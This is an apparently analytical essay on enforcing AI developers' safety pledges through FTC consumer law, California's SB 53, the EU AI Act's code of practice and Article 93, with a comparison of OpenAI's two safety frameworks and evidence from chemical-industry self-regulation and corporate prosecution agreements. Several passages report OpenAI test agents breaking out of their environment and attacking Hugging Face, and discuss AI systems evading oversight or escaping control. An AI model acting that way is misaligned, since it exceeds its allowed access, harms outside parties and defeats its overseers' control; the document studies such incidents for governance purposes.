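A regulator can sometimes enforce a company's safety promise without negotiating a settlement first. If the company misleads customers about safety, consumer law may apply. In California, a large AI developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. In the European Union, a developer can sign a voluntary code to show that it complies with a binding law. If a developer offers commitments, the European Commission can also make them legally binding.

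### Promises that mislead customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A safety promise can lead to a deception case in four steps:

- **Statement.** The company tells the public something about its safety practices. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote that it monitors all internal deployments of its frontier models that use tools.
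- **Contradiction.** The company does something else. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one team ran such a model for three months without monitoring.
- **Effect on customers.** A bank might choose a coding agent partly because it trusts the developer's monitoring. The FTC does not have to find a customer who relied on the statement, provided the statement was likely to influence customers' decisions.
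- **Action.** The FTC demands documents and testimony, then sues or settles.

State authorities can do much the same under their own consumer laws. California did so in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI after an investigation. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under such laws in October.

The FTC interprets a statement as an ordinary consumer would, so vague wording protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute. The agency has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis but settled most of them, so judges have seldom tested the approach.

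A company that honestly planned to hire an auditor by December but couldn't find one may have broken its promise without deceiving anyone. The FTC would have a better case if the company left the promise on its website after abandoning the plan, or announced an auditor it had not hired. Even then, a first case usually leads to an order, and large penalties follow only if the company violates that order, as Facebook allegedly did.

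The current FTC has also narrowed its view of what AI companies are responsible for. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool (Mintz, 2026). The agency's only two commissioners concluded that Rytr had not violated section 5 and that the potential for users to misuse an AI tool was not enough to establish a violation. They also cited the Trump administration's AI policy. The FTC may therefore be reluctant to sue a developer merely because its model could help someone do harm. The decision matters less when a company misdescribes its own safeguards, because the misleading statement is then the company's own.

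### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC took the first steps in its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to a source cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 30 September a senior FTC official confirmed that the inquiry covered the whole industry. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which had examined incidents for both companies.

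On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an agency spokesperson who confirmed the demands. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency is considering a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they did.

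On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not say whether OpenAI was among them. Anthropic, which applied to go public the same day, warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Infobae reports that by 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony.

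The FTC's inquiry may never address pledges. A source told The Indian Express that the agency will probably look at harm to consumers from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The FTC could treat causing such harm as an unfair practice even if the developer had made no promise. It would have to show that the harm was substantial, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that no benefit outweighed it.

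Officials have threatened to enforce existing law, which is different from claiming that the Accord is enforceable. Baker Botts reports that President Trump and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, have stressed strict enforcement of existing laws, and that the White House task force will consider how liability law applies to AI companies. Ferguson has also rejected the idea that an AI system is responsible for its own actions, saying that reviews of the records showed the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own.

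In 2023, before the Accord, lawyers could argue that the FTC would find ways to enforce that year's White House commitments, because consumers had heard a clear message about safety. The same argument applies to the Accord, particularly since the companies presented it as a way to build trust. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said it was in the company's own interest for people to feel it builds AI safely. The FTC could cite a remark like this as evidence that the pledge was meant to influence customers.

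The Accord's wording is a harder problem because it defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls" and proposes no way to measure them, as the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky points out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The FTC would struggle to prove a breach of such wording, as with its order against LabMD. It could much more easily prove that a company had announced an independent auditor but had none. Deception law is therefore most useful against false statements about governance and process terms.

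Lehane also said that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. If they do, customers and the FTC will have clearer statements to rely on, and the companies will face greater legal risk, so a cautious company might prefer to keep its promises vague.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, removes the need to show that a broken promise misled customers. California adopted it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of them must publish a framework that describes how it:

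- tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and sets thresholds for this
- reduces the risk and reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- responds to critical safety incidents
- manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight
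- makes sure that its staff follow the framework.

The developer then breaks the law if it departs from its framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. False statements are exempt if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

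Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We will have an outside laboratory test every new model for biological risks." If the company releases a model without the test, the attorney general can prove a breach by asking for the laboratory's report. If the company instead writes, "We may ask outside laboratories to test our models," it can skip the test without breaching the framework. SB 53 requires companies to cover certain subjects, but it sets no maximum level of risk and largely leaves companies to decide how much to promise on each subject.

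The penalty is also small for the largest developers, which might lose more than $1 million from a single day's delay to a release. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could still be expensive in other ways, for example if customers or investors used it in lawsuits.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes these duties only in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how a company can fulfil them.

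A company that signs the code and follows it can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way. The European Commission can investigate either company and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

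A signatory that ignores the code loses a convenient way to prove compliance, and the Commission may conclude that it has also broken the Act. The signatory does not face a fine for breaking the code itself, but the Commission can take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine for breaking the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies signed the Accord a year later. This is consistent with companies signing more readily when a promise has no legal consequences, though Meta also objected to the code's contents.

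The code consists mainly of process terms. A signatory must, for example, write a safety framework, define levels of risk, evaluate its models and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. It must not proceed with a model unless it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This requirement resembles a threshold pledge because the company largely sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can challenge the company's reasoning.

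### Commitments under Article 93(3)

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission a way to make a particular company's promise binding. The procedure resembles the one that the Italian competition authority used with DeepSeek:

1. The Commission becomes concerned about a systemic risk from a model and considers requesting measures from the provider.
2. It opens a structured dialogue with the provider.
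3. The provider offers commitments to reduce the risk.
4. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can make those commitments binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A provider might accept this to avoid harsher measures, since the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act expressly allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93. It is less explicit about breaking commitments that a company itself offered, but the Commission could presumably then request measures.

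The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93(3) so far, but its enforcement powers are only a few months old. OpenAI wrote in a November blog post that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. If OpenAI offered this as a commitment after another escape, the Commission could make it legally binding. An inspector could check this commitment more easily than a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

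### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI now has one safety policy it wrote for itself and another it wrote to satisfy the law. It adopted the current version of the first, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 and published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The second is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code, so only a departure from that document counts as a breach of an SB 53 framework.

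Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework a "narrower, weaker version" of the Preparedness Framework and gives four examples, which are the first four rows of the table. The other rows show differences that Not For Private Gain does not list.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Stronger text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | Halt at a "Critical" capability level until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | No express duty to halt | Preparedness |
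| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants this and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input | Preparedness, slightly |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves descriptions of the dangers, judges whether models reach thresholds and assesses safeguards | Makes recommendations; the text does not say who decides whether a model reaches a threshold | Preparedness |
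| Internal models | Covers important agents used only inside OpenAI, and Critical models during development | Mainly covers released models, and internal ones "in some cases" | Preparedness |
| Size of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Frontier Governance |
| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control more generally | Frontier Governance, partly |
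| Careless competitors | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions | No such exception | Frontier Governance |
| Changes to the text | No deadline for publishing changes | OpenAI publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days | Frontier Governance |

Not For Private Gain is right that a duty to halt is missing. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that an unacceptable risk should block approval, but the only consequence the framework clearly states is that OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

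The coalition's point about outside testing is weaker. The word "will" in the Preparedness Framework applies only after OpenAI has decided that a release deserves outside testing, so OpenAI has nearly as much freedom under either text. The EU code also limits what OpenAI gains from the word "may". Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for an evaluator and found none.

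The Safety Advisory Group's stronger role matters less than the table suggests, because OpenAI's leadership can still overrule the group. But the Frontier Governance Framework names OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU as the legal entities responsible for compliance, which helps a regulator know whom to sue.

The difference in coverage of internal models is probably the most important, because OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face. The newer framework still covers some internal models if the risk comes from their getting around oversight, and its definition of loss of control includes evading a developer's controls. The agents arguably did that when they broke out of their test environment, but the framework's words "in some cases" would give OpenAI room to dispute that it covers the incident.

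OpenAI commits to less than its wider list of risks suggests. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no risk levels for it. The list also includes nuclear and radiological threats, but OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical ones.

The Frontier Governance Framework makes a more solid improvement by leaving out the Preparedness Framework's exception for careless competitors. That exception lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and conclude that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Without the exception, OpenAI would find it harder to cite a competitor as an excuse under SB 53.

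It is accurate to call the newer text "narrower" in its coverage of models under development, but not in the size and kinds of harm it covers. "Weaker" is accurate for the duty to halt, but SB 53 gives the attorney general a direct way to enforce the newer text. The comparison with the EU framework is incomplete because OpenAI has published only a summary of that framework, and the Commission may have a stricter text.

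### The duty to halt after Astra

Events in the summer of 2026 showed how the missing duty could have mattered. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August, OpenAI warned that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and paused some of its work. It also began to rewrite the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

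OpenAI restarted its largest frontier training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain objects that the company then classified Astra as Critical without first adding the necessary safeguards to the framework, and says the company was improvising them. OpenAI could answer that it had decided on stronger safeguards before resuming, and that the duty to halt required it to specify them but not to publish them first. It is also unclear whether the run involved a model at the Critical level.

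If the duty to halt had been in the Frontier Governance Framework, California's attorney general could have asked a court to settle these questions under SB 53. Because the duty was in the Preparedness Framework instead, he could use that document only indirectly, for example as evidence that OpenAI had misled the public. A company that keeps its stronger promises in a separate voluntary document therefore reduces its legal risk but does not remove it.

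Critics claimed that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework that May. It may have wanted a document that was harder to breach, but it also had an ordinary reason to write a single text that met the requirements of both SB 53 and the EU code.

### What a company can reasonably guarantee

There is a good case for making only those promises enforceable that a company can guarantee. A research policy can include ambitious ideas that may prove impractical. If a company could be penalized for not carrying out everything in its policy, its lawyers would remove the uncertain parts and the public would learn less about its plans. OpenAI (2026) takes a similar position, saying that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation and includes practices beyond current legal requirements.

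The public may also have lost less than the comparison suggests. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A court would have had trouble enforcing those sections even if OpenAI had copied them into the newer document.

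This defence works well for outcome terms. A company cannot guarantee that no model will ever escape, and an honest company might refuse to sign such a promise. The defence works less well for the duty to halt, because OpenAI controls its own computers and can stop a training run whenever it wants, though doing so might be very expensive. Outside testing is in between, since a suitable evaluator may not be available. OpenAI could still have promised to look for one and to explain publicly if it found none.

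Enforcement can therefore make promises more reliable while also making them smaller. A legislature can limit this effect by writing the minimum promise itself.

### Audit laws and the FRONTIER Act

Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require safety plans and critical incident reports, with Illinois also requiring safety audits. An audit duty is a process term. It goes further than SB 53's rule on outside assessors because a company cannot satisfy it by writing that it "may" consult someone. In October 2026, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

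At the federal level, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. The elements that Crowell & Moring describe fit easily into the three kinds of terms:

- **Internal risk management** is a process term.
- **Corporate governance requirements** are governance terms.
- **Independent third-party evaluation** is a process term.

Like the Accord, the bill would mainly regulate how companies organise and check their work. None of the elements above sets a limit on incidents or harm. The important difference is that a law can also bind developers that never signed a pledge, and no developer can withdraw from it when a competitor becomes less careful.

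Some of the largest developers support moving toward enforceable rules. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules. They cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet their safety standards. A statute could make such pauses mandatory, but only if it specified what standard a model must meet and who decides whether the model has met it.

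## Whether governance terms change what companies do

Both pledges and new laws mainly call for committees, audits and reports from AI developers. Whether such terms make AI safer depends on whether companies carry them out, whether companies then make different decisions, and whether those decisions reduce harm.

A company that promises to set up a board safety committee has kept its promise once the committee exists and meets. The committee has changed the company's decisions if, for example, the company releases a model a month later than its managers would have chosen. The delay has reduced harm if it prevents break-ins. A company can succeed at one step and fail at the next, because a diligent committee may still approve everything, and engineers may spend the extra month fixing the wrong fault.

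A researcher can use records of a company's actions to establish whether it carried out a term. Judging how the term affected decisions or harm is much harder, because the researcher must compare what happened with what would have happened without the term.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. They covered the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for proof in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled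 the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of either 17% or 23%. Wang and colleagues give both figures, apparently because they scored the software company Palantir at zero in one version of the results and at 100% in another.

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found too little public proof, even if it had kept its promise. An average of 17% could therefore mean that companies kept 17% of their promises and published proof every time, or that they kept 85% and published proof for a fifth of those. Companies have a good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since the details could help a thief. The low score for third-party reporting, 34%, is harder to excuse, because companies had promised rewards to outsiders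 who report flaws, and such rewards only work if outsiders know about them.

Some scores are probably too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no models that generate either, and they mostly received full marks automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

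Even when a company deserves its point, the pledge may not have changed what it did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

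### Assessments of safety frameworks

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, yet eight of the 20 companies that had promised one under the Seoul commitments had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories. France's Mistral had not published one either, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

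In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the text of the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what the companies promised, not whether they did it. They are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach.

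The typical company was furthest behind its best competitors on governance. A framework that combined the best governance terms from all 12 companies would score 75%, while the median was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most companies could greatly improve their governance terms by copying one another, though the researchers warn that a company can write good terms and ignore them. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, after promising to share evaluation results. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its third-placed framework.

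Companies also rewrite their frameworks, so a researcher has to know which version was in force. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared every public version of 12 developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had changed. The accounts missed 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient standard that accepted a mention of the general type of commitment. A researcher who relied on these accounts could easily conclude that a company had kept a commitment it had weakened.

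The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including the tests companies have run, their whistleblowing policies and their handling of safety incidents. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index covers both promises and conduct, but the experts chose their own weights, so an overall grade does not show which of the two a company did badly on. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

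There is less evidence about whether governance terms change companies' decisions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. A pledge cannot change a decision if the company removes it before it would apply. The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to safety policies and alleged violations, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend to set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. But a list of violations omits the times companies kept their commitments. By contrast, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has testified that the committee's requests delayed models, although outsiders cannot tell what managers would have done without them.

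None of these assessments shows whether harm fell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain and notes that no standardised external audits exist.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have much better data on pollution. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examines Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical manufacturers created in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster and other events damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt it. It included more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress in a yearly report signed by the chief executive. The association had not expelled any company for falling short.

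King and Lenox used federal data on toxic releases from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, for the years 1987 to 1996. They first adjusted each plant's emissions for toxicity:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released, and w is the chemical's toxicity weight, which is 1 divided by the number of pounds at which a company must report an accidental spill. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would therefore score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

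There was no evidence that members of the programme reduced their emissions faster than non-members. In some calculations, members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between firms. The evidence that the programme had no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. If King and Lenox had compared only members' emissions before and after 1989, Responsible Care could have looked like a great success. The same problem arises when an AI company reports fewer incidents after setting up a committee, because other companies' incidents may have fallen too.

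Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to take part. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave them some protection, because outsiders would find it harder to tell a dirty company from a clean one that followed the same code. They also mention that members may have reported their emissions more accurately and so only looked dirtier.

King and Lenox measured emissions, a close proxy for harm, but not whether members followed the codes. Their result could mean that members ignored the codes, or that they followed them and the codes did little good.

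The industry later changed the programme. In 2002 a spokesman told the student newspaper at Duke University that a modernised management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King has since argued that effective self-regulation needs outside pressure and impartial checks, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

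The American nuclear industry had both. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement comes from a detailed study of one industry, with no comparison group like the chemical plants outside Responsible Care.

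### Laws that require companies to plan

Some American states require plants that use toxic chemicals to review their processes and plan how to prevent pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) found lower toxic releases where these laws applied.

This is a surprisingly good result for process terms, especially since a Massachusetts plant does not have to carry out its plan. The reason may be that managers who had to study their waste found savings they wanted to make anyway.

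Responsible Care asked for similar work. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, treat it and a federal law on accident planning as two examples of the same approach. The different results therefore probably have more to do with how the schemes applied than with the idea of planning:

- **Legal duty.** A plant that ignores a planning law breaks the law, whereas a Responsible Care member risked little more than embarrassment in front of its peers.
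- **Selection.** Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, and dirtier ones did so more often. A state law covers careful and careless plants alike, though the states that pass such laws may also have stricter inspectors or more public pressure.
- **Measured emissions.** Federal law required most large plants to report toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care or had to plan. Reporting alone therefore can't explain the difference, but it may have made planning more useful by letting managers and outsiders see whether a plan worked.

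Plants report their own releases, so the figures may not be fully accurate. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Two studies also cannot show which of the three differences mattered most.

### Reforms after corporate crime

Governance terms are also common in agreements between prosecutors and companies suspected of crimes. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the prosecutor suspends the charges while the company carries out reforms. Under a non-prosecution agreement, the prosecutor files no charges as long as the company meets the terms. The California memorandum was a similar exchange.

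Kaal and Lacine's *The Effect of Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements on Corporate Governance* examines all 271 public agreements of this kind from 1993 to 2013. About 97% of the agreements required governance changes; 38% required changes to the board, and 46% required monitoring. About 30% required the company to change how it did business, which could mean closing a whole unit.

These percentages show what prosecutors asked for, not whether companies did it or whether misconduct fell. Kaal and Lacine call it unclear whether the agreements can bring lasting reform. Research on the effects started late, and De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) believed theirs was the first empirical study of how deferred prosecution affects a company's longer-term performance.

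*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compared listed American companies that made such agreements with companies that pleaded guilty, using cases settled between 2003 and 2018. Companies with agreements became less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an enforcement action over their accounts, but they were more likely than those that pleaded guilty to violate federal, state or local regulations afterwards.

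Prosecutors choose which companies to offer an agreement, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Shirley's count also leaves out misconduct that the authorities did not punish. She reports that Gallo and colleagues found that companies under an independent monitor committed fewer regulatory violations during their probation, but that violations rose when it ended. This suggests that monitoring changed the companies' behaviour, but not permanently.

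Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019) argues that the agreements do not prevent repeat offences. The group points to large companies that have avoided prosecution more than once, but their records do not show how many of them would also have reoffended after a conviction.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Responsible Care is a good warning for the Accord, because both let companies write their own standards and neither has penalties. The main difference is that the Accord has only six signatories, while 160 firms were taking part in Responsible Care by 1996. Six companies are easier to watch, which makes AI look more like the nuclear industry. But nuclear operators competed less with one another, and they had a regulator that could shut them down.

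Bennear's result is more encouraging, but it probably applies best to frequent problems. A chemical plant releases waste every year, so its managers can soon see whether their plan works. A developer could learn in the same way from incidents in which agents access external systems during tests, provided it detects those incidents. It would learn very little this way about preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

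The finding about monitors probably applies more widely, because it concerns how companies behave under observation. If companies are more careful only while somebody is watching, a four-month assessment like Apollo Research's at OpenAI may have little lasting effect, and the FTC's 20-year order against Facebook seems more sensible. However, unlike Apollo, a monitor of a convicted or suspected company usually has a prosecutor's backing.

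The small number of AI companies also makes any effect hard to detect. If six companies had a new governance term and six did not, and the term halved serious incidents from two a year per company to one, the two groups would have about six and 12 incidents in the first year. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. Researchers would need about four years to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even if they counted every incident and the incidents were independent. By comparison, King and Lenox had more than 22,000 yearly observations of plants.

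### A study that could separate the three questions

Researchers could still learn more if they had access to confidential records. Companies could grant that access voluntarily, or a regulator with the power to demand documents could run the study.

Before the study starts, the researchers archive every company's commitments, as Zhu did, and decide what evidence would show that a company had kept each one. This prevents a company from improving its result by quietly rewriting a promise.

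To find out whether a company carried out its terms, inspectors check a random sample of clauses against internal records and mark each one "kept", "broken" or "no access". The "no access" mark keeps secrecy from being counted as failure. Inspectors also score the same clauses from public documents alone. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how far a public score like that of Wang and colleagues understates compliance.

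To test whether a safety committee changes a company's decisions, researchers have managers file a sealed record of each plan before the managers know whether the committee will review it. The researchers later compare the record with what the company did. Managers sometimes change their minds without a committee, so the researchers need a comparison group. The company could send every high-risk decision to the committee but choose at random which minor ones to send, such as whether an internal agent may use another tool. If the company changed 25 of 100 reviewed minor plans and 10 of 100 unreviewed ones, the committee's estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25.

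This estimate might be too low, because managers who expect a possible review may choose a safer plan from the start. The researchers would also learn little from it about major releases, where commercial pressure is much greater. For those, they would have to rely on the sealed plans, minutes and interviews.

To test whether harm fell, the researchers count unauthorised intrusions per million agent runs. They use reports from victims and outsiders as well as the company's own, and correct the count with staged break-ins. Companies introduce the governance term at different times, so the researchers can compare those that already have it with those that do not yet have it. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* similarly uses differences in when pollution-prevention programmes began.

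The Accord is badly suited to this last comparison because all six signatories have the same deadlines. Researchers could compare them with companies that did not sign, but would face the selection problem that King and Lenox found in the chemical industry. A legislature could make the comparison easier by phasing in a new audit duty for companies in random order.

The combination of answers would show where a governance term had failed:

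| Carried out? | Decisions changed? | Harm fell? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The company ignored the term |
| Yes | No | No | The committee or audit exists but has no influence |
| Yes | Yes | No | The new decisions did not address the causes of harm, or the study was too small to detect an effect |
| Yes | No | Yes | Something else reduced harm, such as better models |
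| Yes | Yes | Yes | The term probably helped, if harm fell more than at the comparison companies |
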